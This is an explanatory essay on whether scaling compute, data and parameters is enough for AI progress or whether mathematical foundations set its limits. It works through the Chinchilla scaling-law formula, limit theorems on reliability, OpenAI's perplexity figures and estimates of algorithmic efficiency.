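# Whether Scale Alone Is Enough for AI Progress, and Whether Mathematics Sets Its Limits

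## The two claims and the argument between them

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved over the past decade largely through scaling. Developers built systems with more parameters and trained them on more data with more computing power, while the basic design changed comparatively little. Some researchers and executives expect more scale to keep producing more capable systems for as long as anyone can pay for it. Others, many of them mathematicians, hold that proofs already show that scale cannot do some things, that the failures of systems in everyday use confirm this, and that AI needs better foundations more than bigger data centres. The two sides often mean different things when they say scale is or isn't "enough".

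### What developers scale up

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a number computed from the sum. Nobody sets the weights by hand. They make up most of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it behaves. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) report 117 million parameters for GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's series of language models, and over a trillion for GPT-4, though OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 doesn't give a parameter count.

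Training sets a model's parameters. A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text that people wrote. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training program uses the probability of the token that actually came next to compute the loss, a measure of how bad the prediction was. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 2.30 for one tenth, and zero for certainty. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller, and goes on to the next batch of text. As developers add parameters, data and computing power, the average loss falls along a smooth curve. The scaling laws are the formulas that researchers have fitted to that curve.

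Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used on a model, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, takes a lot of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes pretraining runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

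A pretrained model can continue a text but has not yet been trained to get things right. Developers train it to do so with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics and programming, a program can often score the attempt by checking the answer or running the code. Developers also use compute when the model is in use, called inference compute, for repeated attempts at a problem or for a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that the model writes out and uses to reach its answer. An agent carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a file system. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from training after the pretraining stage and from inference compute, and less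 from model size alone. Scale in the broad sense includes both, since it covers the compute used to train and run a model.

### The case for scale

The best-known statement of the case is *The Bitter Lesson*, a two-page essay by Rich Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning. It reviews seventy years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform others by a large margin. Sutton's explanation is mostly economic. The cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, but within a single research project the available computation looks fixed, so the quickest way to get a better result is to build in what people already know about the subject. Computation then becomes cheaper, and a cruder method that can use more of it overtakes the one built on that knowledge.

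Sutton gives four examples. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how good players understand the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later, except that programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, entrants who drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more computation. Computer vision researchers once searched images for edges and standard shapes, but have abandoned those methods for neural networks. Sutton concludes that built-in knowledge always helps at first, but later stops adding much and holds back progress, and that the breakthrough comes from the opposite approach. He names search and learning as two methods that seem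 to scale without limit.

Sutton's essay argues against building human knowledge of a subject into a program by hand. He does not attack mathematical theory about learning. But he lists "symmetries", along with space and objects, among the things researchers should stop trying to build in, and symmetry is the sort of structure a geometer would want to contribute. A few paragraphs earlier, he allows that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances. Convolution applies the same small filter at every position of an image, which in effect builds in the fact that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. So Sutton leaves some room for mathematical structure, but he doesn't say how much.

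Sutton also does not think the essay vindicates today's language models. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Patel said that people had used the essay to justify scaling them up. Sutton replied that language models clearly use massive computation, but also build in a great deal of human knowledge, since they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to surpass them, which would make language models another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and was overtaken. Other researchers are pursuing different methods for their own reasons.

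Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a bolder claim in February 2025. In *Three Observations*, a short essay on the economics of AI, he wrote that the intelligence of a model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", and he named the resources as training compute, data and inference compute. As a formula:

intelligence ≈ a + b × log₁₀(resources)

Here a and b are constants. Multiplying the resources by ten always adds b to the intelligence, so the gains never stop, but each requires ten times as many resources as the last. A developer who raises spending from $100 million to $1 billion gains b. Raising it to $10 billion adds another b, and raising it to $100 billion adds a third.

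Altman's other two observations are meant to show why spending more can still make sense despite that. He wrote that the cost of using AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold every twelve months. He also wrote that the economic value of intelligence that rises in equal steps is "super-exponential", so a step that costs ten times as much will eventually be worth more than ten times as much. He gives a figure for the falling cost (a drop of about 150 times in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024) but none for the value. He also gives no unit for intelligence, which matters because a quantity that rises in equal steps on one scale can flatten or steepen on another. He does assert without qualification that the scaling laws behind the prediction "are accurate over many orders of magnitude". He runs a company whose plans depend on that, but other people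 can check the claim because it is about measurements.

### The case for foundations

A year later, in February 2026, Peter Grindrod, a professor in the University of Oxford's Mathematical Institute, set out the opposing view in *How and why mathematics will both underpin and lead the next generation*, written for the university. He accepts that present methods "have delivered impressive results", but objects that they are opaque and carry hidden biases, so people struggle to examine, explain or formally trust what happens inside them. In his view, this was tolerable while AI only made recommendations, but becomes serious once AI supports decisions, and more so once it acts partly on its own.

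He proposes treating mathematical structure as the "scaffolding" of intelligent systems, rather than as something engineers can "bolt on" afterwards to analyse errors. Probability, geometry and topology (the study of properties of shape that survive stretching) describe how data are laid out and where a system draws the boundary between one answer and another, and so how a tiny change in the input can produce a large change in the outcome. Optimisation and the theory of dynamical systems deal with whether a learning procedure settles down, and how it goes wrong when it does not. Information theory establishes what anyone can and cannot infer from finite data. Together, these fields should yield provable results, bounds on performance and some guarantees of behaviour.

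Grindrod's second, more speculative hope is that mathematics will produce new kinds of AI. He thinks systems with something like human creativity and abstraction would need new frameworks, perhaps from category theory or non-classical logics. He points to public-key cryptography, compressed sensing and modern control theory, which all began as mathematical ideas and became industrial necessities. This hope conflicts with the view of Sutton, who would expect a framework modelled on human thought to help for a while and then lose to something simpler with more compute. Their arguments barely overlap on guarantees, which Sutton's essay does not discuss.

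The article also has a national purpose. "Scale alone is not our comparative advantage", Grindrod writes of the United Kingdom, which he thinks would struggle to distinguish itself by copying the United States or China. This would be a reason for Britain to fund mathematics even if scale were all that AI needed. Grindrod is a co-investigator of the Erlangen AI Hub, a research programme on the mathematics of AI. The hub's *Mathematics and the Future of AI* puts his point more strongly than he does, saying that engineering alone cannot deal with reliability, bias and formal guarantees. The same page concedes that nobody yet rigorously understands why modern systems work or when they fail.

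An advisory group of the American Mathematical Society similarly argued in January 2024 that without such understanding nobody can design AI predictably or guarantee how it will behave. The group's example is a driver-assistance system that read a speed limit of 35 as 85 when the middle stroke of the 3 was slightly longer, a difference that a person would easily see. Soon Hoe Lim, a mathematician at KTH in Stockholm, takes a milder position. In *Understanding and Shaping AI Is Also a Job for Applied Mathematicians*, Lim calls the usual description of AI as a triumph of data, computation and scale "correct, but incomplete".

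The most concise version comes from a working group of the Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, a British body. The statistician Yi Yu of the University of Warwick presented it for the group at a meeting of British heads of mathematics departments, listed in the programme for 1 May 2026 (HoDoMS, 2026). Yu's *How do we articulate the role of the mathematical sciences in AI?* offers five theses: mathematics explains AI; mathematics "sets the limit of AI"; making AI trustworthy is fundamentally a mathematical problem; AI raises new questions for mathematicians; and fundamental research matters.

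The slides contain no argument for any of the theses. They opened a discussion, and the questions that follow are about whether mathematicians should describe themselves as contributors to AI or as "foundational to it", and how to keep engineering from overshadowing mathematics in public accounts of AI. The theses are partly a profession's account of its own importance. They may still be true, but support for "mathematics sets the limit of AI" has to come from people who have tried to prove limits.

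### What "suffices" could mean

Much of the disagreement between Altman and Grindrod disappears once we specify what scale is supposed to be enough for. Altman claims that adding resources will keep increasing capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats even this as unsettled. It finds current trends consistent with further improvement, and considers it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or level off for lack of data or energy, continue at its present rate, or speed up dramatically because AI systems begin to accelerate AI research.

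Human parity is the stronger claim that scale will bring systems up to human level in every area. Continued progress does not guarantee this. Systems could keep improving without ever reaching human level, or improve quickly in mathematics while some ordinary skill stays where it was. The report describes current capabilities as "jagged". In late 2025, when it was written, leading systems answered expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture, reason about physical space or recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. Altman's definition of artificial general intelligence, which he admits is loose, requires human-level work on increasingly complex problems "in many fields". A system could meet that definition and still fall short in the fields where a particular employer or hospital needs help.

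Another question is whether scale makes systems reliable enough to trust with something that matters. Reliability is different from capability. A pocket calculator is reliable but can do almost nothing, while a system that cuts its error rate from 10% to 1% has improved enormously but is still unusable for a job that tolerates one error in a million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that current techniques reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. Grindrod writes almost entirely about reliability. Sutton does not discuss it, and Altman mentions only that software agents will need "lots of human supervision" and will be "surprisingly bad" at some things.

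The word "mathematics" needs the same treatment, because Yu's first three theses describe different kinds of work. Setting a limit means proving that no system of a stated kind can do a stated thing. Explaining AI means showing why a trained network behaves as it does, for instance why its loss falls along one curve and not another. Making AI trustworthy, in the mathematical sense, means guaranteeing by proof that a particular system, under stated conditions, will fail at no more than a stated rate.

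Success at one of these tasks does not ensure success at the others. Meteorologists know the equations of the atmosphere well but cannot guarantee next month's weather. A proof of a limit may be even less useful to someone who wants a guarantee. Majumdar (2026) makes this complaint in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* about earlier theorems on hallucination, the tendency of models to present false statements as fact. Those theorems prove that failure must occur but do not show how much to expect on a given task.

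### The argument in four premises

No single author makes the whole case against scale. Parts of it appear in Grindrod's article, Yu's slides, and papers such as those by Majumdar and by Mohsin and colleagues, and each writer relies on some parts more than others. The combined argument is as follows.

1. Scaling laws are fitted curves with no guarantee behind them.
2. Limit theorems hold at every size.
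3. Deployed systems fail in ways that scale has not cured.
4. Mathematics can supply what is missing.

Therefore foundations, not scale, will decide how far AI goes.

The premise about scaling laws bears on continued progress because anyone who forecasts the next model from the last ten is extrapolating beyond the data. Majumdar, who goes on to propose his own derivation, writes that the loss curves are usually "measured, fitted, and extrapolated with no account of where they come from". The premise does not contradict Altman, since a curve can fit every measurement so far even if no one can explain why it should fit the next one. It also bears less directly on human parity, because a scaling law predicts loss, and someone still has to show what a given loss means for a skill that people care about.

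The argument then moves from guarantees to limit theorems, which concern what nobody can achieve. Mohsin and colleagues offer proofs that every language model must give false answers to some questions, whatever its architecture, training or prompts. They argue against what they call a "prevailing belief that scale itself can indefinitely extend intelligence", under which every failure is an engineering obstacle that more data, parameters or alignment work will remove. Majumdar proves a different kind of limit, a ceiling on reliability that varies by task and depends on how much of the right answer the input determines. He calls it "architecture-free" and "scale-free", though for some tasks the ceiling is perfect reliability, and for others a user can raise it by supplying information that the prompt left out.

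Both results apply most directly to reliability, because they rule out a system that is never wrong. How much they constrain further progress depends on how close present systems already are to the limits. They matter for human parity only if people are not subject to the same limits.

Of the four premises, only the one about deployed systems rests on observation alone, and each new generation of models tests it again. It mainly concerns reliability, but it also concerns human parity where machines fail at things most people find easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists failures that include invented facts, faulty code and misleading advice. The premise also asserts that such failures have persisted as models grew, and the argument works only if they persist because of something scale cannot fix, rather than something it has not fixed yet. Mohsin and colleagues take the strong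 view that larger models "fail more confidently" and that the causes lie in computation and statistics themselves.

The remaining claim is that mathematics can supply what is missing, which could be a guarantee of reliability or a new kind of system that allows continued progress. Grindrod hopes for both. The American Mathematical Society's advisory group makes a narrower claim, that knowing when an AI trained in one setting can work reliably in another is "a fundamentally mathematical problem". That doesn't guarantee a solution, since mathematical problems can stay unsolved for centuries.

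This last premise is also hard to reconcile with the one about limit theorems. A theorem that covers every system a computer can run also covers the systems mathematicians design, so better foundations could not remove the limit. They could show where it lies, or help to build a system that declines to answer when it gets too close to the limit. A defender of the argument has to say which of these would count as deciding how far AI goes.

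How much the conclusion claims depends on whether "how far" refers to reliability or capability. Three of the premises, those about limit theorems, deployed systems and what mathematics can supply, support it as a claim about reliability. It has much less support as a claim about capability, because the lack of a guarantee behind the scaling laws is not evidence that the gains will stop, and a limit theorem matters to capability only if the limit is close enough to affect what systems can do in practice.

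Saying "not scale" also assumes that foundations and scale compete. Sutton thought something similar about human knowledge and computation. He wrote that the two "need not run counter to each other, but in practice they tend to", because time a researcher spends on one is taken from the other. Whether mathematical theory competes with scale in that way, or makes scale more productive, is a question about the history of AI research.

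## What scaling laws say and how far they can be trusted

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes on different amounts of text and recorded each model's loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, they reported that the loss followed power laws, falling as model size or the amount of text grew. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor, so the points lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The exponent for data was 0.095, so each doubling of the training text multiplied the loss by 2^−0.095, or about 0.94. A developer could train a few small models, fit a line to their losses and extend it to predict the loss of a larger model before training it.

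Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that developers with ten times the compute train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Gopher, a model from Google's DeepMind laboratory, fitted that pattern, with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens of training text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that parameters and data should instead grow in roughly equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its text, for about the same compute. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks. The earlier extrapolation had correctly predicted that loss would fall with scale, but for two years it gave developers the wrong advice on how best to reduce it.

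### The formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their experiments in one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. After "My sister's name is", for example, even a perfect predictor has to spread its probability over many names. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little data. A and B scale these penalties, and the exponents α and β determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

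Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The parameter term is 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34, or about 0.083, and the data term is 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28, or about 0.163. Adding both to the floor of 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the compute is about 6 × N × D, or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla. A developer with ten times that budget can multiply both N and D by the square root of ten, which is about 3.16. Repeating the calculation for larger budgets gives these figures:

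| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from too few parameters | Loss from too little data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 10× | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.865 |
| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |
| 1,000× | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.026 | 0.062 | 1.778 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.072, the second by 0.051 and the third by 0.036. Most of the loss is a floor, E, that more scale cannot reduce. Only 0.247 of Chinchilla's loss of 1.937 lies above E, and removing half of that takes a hundred times the compute.

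Researchers often quote perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, instead of the loss itself. Chinchilla's predicted perplexity is 6.9, which means it would be as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.9 equally likely tokens. Ten times the compute would lower the perplexity to 6.5, and the floor is 5.4.

Altman's rule, that intelligence rises by an equal step with every tenfold increase in resources, does not follow from this formula, because each tenfold increase reduces loss by less than the one before. The rule would hold only if the later, smaller reductions raised intelligence as much as the earlier, larger ones.

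### Fitted rules and derived laws

Hoffmann and colleagues found the five constants by fitting the formula to their results. They did not derive them from anything more basic, though some theorists have since proposed derivations of the exponents. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI reconstructed many of the original data points from a published figure and refitted the formula. They got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69, and a data exponent of 0.37 instead of 0.28. They also found the original confidence intervals implausibly narrow. They calculated that intervals that tight would have required more than 600,000 experiments, and that the DeepMind team had probably run fewer than 500.

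With the revised constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97, and ten times the compute lowers it to 1.92. That fall of 0.05 is fairly similar to the 0.07 predicted with the original constants. But the two fits' floors differ by 0.13, which is more than either predicted fall. The formula is therefore much better for predicting the next model's loss than for predicting the lowest loss that scaling can reach. The largest models in the original experiments had about 16 billion parameters, so the last row of the table, at 2.2 trillion, extrapolates more than a hundredfold.

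Engineers trust some scaling laws far outside the measured range because they can derive them. One tool for this is the Buckingham π theorem, which lets them rewrite a relation among n physical quantities, measured in k independent units, as a relation among n − k pure numbers. A simple pendulum involves four quantities: its swing time, its length, the mass of its bob and the strength of gravity. Their units are built from those of mass, length and time, which leaves one pure number, the swing time multiplied by the square root of gravity over length. For small swings, that number has to be constant. A pendulum four times as long therefore takes twice as long to swing, whether on Earth or on the Moon, and engineers can derive the exponent of one half without fitting it to data.

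Gordon Moore noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he later changed the period to two years. No law of physics required this trend, which became known as Moore's law. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, describes it as an expectation around which an industry organised its investment, and thinks AI scaling has come to work in a similar way. In this sense, the formula for loss is also a rule of thumb, though a sturdy one. Lu notes that the relation between compute and loss has survived changes of architecture, of numerical precision and of the way a model divides work among its parts, any of which might have broken it.

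The Tacoma Narrows bridge in Washington State is the standard warning about rules of thumb. During the 1930s, engineers built suspension bridges with longer spans and shallower, more flexible decks, and the bridges stood. Tacoma Narrows opened in July 1940 with an even slimmer deck. Four months later, a wind of about 40 miles per hour twisted the deck until it broke apart. Older decks had been too heavy and stiff to twist this way, so the record of successful bridges contained no sign of the danger.

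The bridge's designers relied on a derived theory as well as the trend. The theory described how a suspended deck bends under load, and it was sound for the steady forces it covered, but it left out how moving air and a flexible deck act on each other. The Buckingham theorem has the same weakness, since it relates only the quantities somebody thought to list. A derivation is a reason to expect a law to hold in new conditions only if it includes every relevant quantity.

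The similar danger for AI is that some factor that has been negligible at every size so far starts to matter. A shortage of new text is an obvious candidate. But AI developers, unlike bridge builders, can check the curve at intermediate sizes before they commit to the largest run. So the premise that scaling laws carry no guarantee is true but fairly weak. It gives a forecaster reason to widen the error bars, but not to expect that the curve is about to break.

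### Are the exponents too small?

A more damaging possibility is that the curve continues exactly as predicted and still delivers too little. Peter Coveney of University College London and Sauro Succi of the Italian Institute of Technology, both specialists in computer simulation, argue this in *The wall confronting large language models* (2025). They compare language models with the numerical methods that scientists use to simulate fluids or molecules, where theory predicts how fast the error falls as the computation grows.

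The error in a grid simulation shrinks as G^(−p/d), where G is the number of grid points, d is the number of dimensions and p is the method's order of accuracy. For a second-order method in three dimensions the exponent is 2/3, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about 32 times as many points. Grids become impractical as the number of dimensions grows, so scientists turn to Monte Carlo methods, which sample at random and have an exponent of 1/2 in any number of dimensions. With these methods, cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many samples.

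For language models, Coveney and Succi assume an exponent of 0.1, which they call generous, since the values they quote from Kaplan and colleagues are all lower. They acknowledge that no second-order grid method could match 0.1 in more than twenty dimensions, and text has far more than twenty. But an exponent of 0.1 still means that cutting the error to a tenth takes ten billion times the resources. They conclude that raising language models to the standard of reliability that science expects is "intractable by any reasonable measure".

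Coveney and Succi also propose a cause for the low exponents. A neural network can take inputs that follow a bell curve, in which extreme values are very rare, and turn them into outputs that do not, in which extremes are more common. They think this gives the network much of its power to learn, but also makes errors pile up and shrink slowly. They consider this a likely explanation but have not proved it. Their remedy, which is close to Grindrod's, is for researchers to put more weight on understanding the structure of a problem.

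The calculation treats loss as if it were error, and the Chinchilla formula shows part of what is wrong with that. Kaplan's power law heads towards zero, but a perfect predictor of text would still have a loss of about 1.7 or 1.8. Only the excess above the floor is anything like an error. Lu combines the two exponents to show how fast this excess falls when a developer divides compute between parameters and data in the best way:

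L ≈ E + K/C^κ, where κ = αβ/(α + β)

Here C is the compute and K is a constant. With the published Chinchilla values, κ is 0.15, and cutting the excess to a tenth takes about three million times as much compute. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, it takes about 400,000 times as much. Both increases are much smaller than ten billion times, but still far out of reach. Coveney and Succi's pessimism is therefore still justified after the correction, as a claim about loss.

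They acknowledge a gap in their argument as a claim about reliability. Loss, they write, is only a "pseudo-metric". Zero is not obviously its best value, and pushing it too low may make a model's results worse. They conclude that a falling loss does not prove that predictions are getting better. But the same caveat weakens their own argument, because if loss is not a measure of error, a slow fall in loss does not prove that errors fall slowly.

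### From loss to ability

A small fall in loss can accompany a much larger fall in mistakes. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99 and Chinchilla 1.94, a difference of about 3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects, Gopher answered 60% of the questions correctly and Chinchilla 67.5%, so the share of wrong answers fell by almost a fifth, from 40% to 32.5%.

Small differences in loss can matter this much partly because loss is an average per token, so the differences add up over a text. If a model's loss falls by 0.072 on every token, which is the drop between the first two rows of the table, its total loss over a thousand tokens falls by 72, and the probability it gives to the whole text rises by a factor of e^72, or about 10^31. The average also mixes tokens of very different importance. Most tokens in a worked solution are routine, and a model can predict those well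 but miss the one digit on which the answer depends, so learning to get that digit right barely lowers the average.

The way a test is scored can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time, independently, answers 11% of such questions correctly. At 90% per token it answers 35% correctly, and at 99% it answers 90% correctly. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that scoring explains why many abilities seemed to appear suddenly in large models. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, scores rose smoothly.

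Zhengxiao Du and colleagues partly disagreed in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models of several sizes on the same data and found that models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. This suggests that loss tracks something real about ability. But on some tests, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. This happened even when the scoring gave credit for gradual improvement.

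On either account, a slow decline in loss can produce a fast rise in ability, so the small exponents don't show whether capability is near a ceiling. A developer can forecast the next model's loss fairly well, but nobody has a comparable formula for what the model will be able to do. A jump from 35% to 90% also doesn't establish that the remaining errors will become as rare as a laboratory or a hospital needs.

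### What OpenAI's perplexity figures measure

For years the leading companies kept the losses of their largest models secret, so outsiders had to test the scaling laws on smaller ones. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published losses for a series of models from GPT-3.5 to the company's newest. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports them as log-perplexity, another name for the loss. The figures are for base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages of training. The test text is OpenAI's internal code, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot that the company held out of training.

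GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model about 0.76. The typical probability these models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. These losses are far below Chinchilla's 1.94 because code is more repetitive than ordinary prose, so they cannot be compared with Chinchilla's.

Pachocki links the loss figures to abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make productive use of a chain of thought. Below a loss of 0.8, he reports, OpenAI saw "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics, and the model at 0.76 began to resolve open mathematical problems that the company had been giving its systems for more than a year. Coveney and Succi had offered GPT-4.5 as evidence of diminishing returns, describing it as a very large model that relied on pretraining and brought "nothing substantial" in mathematics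 and science. But by late 2026 OpenAI's newer models had made large gains in those fields, with a loss only 0.15 below GPT-4's.

The fall in loss may not have caused those gains. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. In the newsletter commentary *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi accepts the correlation but asks how much of it arises because everything about the models was improving at once. thezvi also observes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then dropped steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI's systems became much more capable during those three years, which thezvi credits almost entirely to reasoning and other training after the pretraining stage. OpenAI likewise notes that its measure misses some gains in ability, because chain-of-thought reasoning greatly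 increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity at all.

Some of the flat stretch may also come from a change in the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, which OpenAI made with GPT-4o. Suppose one model divides a file into 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 90. If a new tokeniser divides the same file into 90 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has an average loss of 1.00. OpenAI may have corrected for this, but thezvi is unsure. If it did not, a real improvement could have looked like none. The commentary also relays a worry from Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement, which thezvi considers possible but unlikely.

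Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, reported that the company's MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test text with the same tokeniser, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Since another developer reported a similar result, a quirk of OpenAI's models is a less likely explanation for the low losses, but a fault in the test text could still explain them.

Using code as the test is a further complication. OpenAI warns that the measure is a poor proxy for the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models trained on. The same must hold to a lesser degree for later models, because putting more code into the training data improves predictions of code whether or not the model improves at anything else. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher and author, mentions the proportion of code in the training data as one of the unglamorous choices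 that may still bring gains. He nevertheless takes the series as confirmation, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), that pretraining still improves models.

The series supports that reading, but it can't show that scale was the reason. OpenAI plotted the losses against the models' dates rather than the compute that went into them. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute together, and in smaller part to automation. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher whom thezvi quotes, emphasized ideas: "With clever ideas, we can make this number smaller." The series includes no figures for parameters, data or compute, so it can't confirm or refute the Chinchilla curve. Raschka asks for a version with training compute on the horizontal axis.

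Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, though he concedes that nobody knows the lowest loss possible on this text. He writes that as models approach that limit, the loss will fall more slowly, but each small fall will bring a larger leap in intelligence. If he is right, a flattening curve would not be a reason for disappointment. But the claim is hard to test because he gives no measure of intelligence separate from the loss, and a flattening curve would fit his prediction and a real end to progress equally well.

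### When data and money run short

In the same month, a panel convened by Stanford University reached a conclusion that seems to contradict Raschka's. The panel wrote the 2026 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which publishes an expert assessment every five years. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021, but finds that it is now "running into data and compute constraints". *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) identifies these constraints as a shortage of new, high-quality data and the excessive cost of compute for the most advanced models. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

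These are limits on what developers can obtain, and the scaling law could hold perfectly even when developers reach them. The Chinchilla formula itself predicts that scaling up one input alone can lower the loss only so far. If a developer can find no more than 1.4 trillion tokens, for example, the data penalty stays at 0.163 however large the model becomes, and the loss can never go below 1.853. A developer who can add data as well as parameters gets below that loss with less than a hundred times Chinchilla's compute.

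Cost is a softer limit, because it depends on how efficiently hardware and software turn money and electricity into training. Lu argues that the compute in a scaling law is an abstract amount of work, and the price of that work can fall. Lu cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed standard in image recognition halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a developer with a constant budget gains the equivalent of ten times as much compute in about four and a half years. Lu also cites a 280-fold fall, over two years, in the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5. At that pace, the cost would fall tenfold in about ten months. Lu warns that the two rates measure different things, and there is no agreed rate for AI as a whole.

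If efficiency stopped improving, each further step down the loss curve would cost more than the last until nobody would pay for it. Lu concludes that continued scaling requires repeated doublings of efficiency. That conclusion is compatible with both the AI100 panel's view and OpenAI's figures. A laboratory short of data and money can still lower its models' loss by finding better algorithms, and OpenAI names research alongside compute as a cause of its recent progress. The published figures cannot show how much the loss would have fallen if OpenAI had kept its 2023 methods and only made the models bigger.

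## What counts as "scale alone"

Researchers outside OpenAI can't run its 2023 methods on its 2026 hardware, but they can make a similar comparison with older and smaller models. They measure algorithmic efficiency, or how much less compute a better method needs to reach the same result. If a new method needs 10^21 FLOP to reach a loss that used to take 10^22, it is ten times as efficient. A developer's "effective compute" is its actual compute multiplied by this gain, which is the amount the old method would have needed to reach the same result.

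### How much came from compute?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5× a year, while efficiency has improved 2–6× a year. Other estimates of efficiency vary much more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal essay, collects figures of 3×, 6× and 16× a year for pretraining. Its best guess is 10× once later training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and found yearly gains ranging from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×.

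The range is so wide because companies rarely publish their training compute, and because most statistical models assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. The range is too wide to show whether compute or ideas contributed more. If compute grows 5× a year, it accounts for 70% of the growth in effective compute (on a logarithmic scale) when efficiency improves 2× a year, 41% when it improves 10×, and 29% when it improves 50×.

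Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace to particular inventions an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small Transformers, the 2017 network design that most language models now use, and swapped out one improvement at a time to see how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than 2×. Together, the changes they tested reduced it by 7.9× compared with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. Published estimates for improvements they had not tested brought the total to about 76×, which left most of the 22,000× unexplained.

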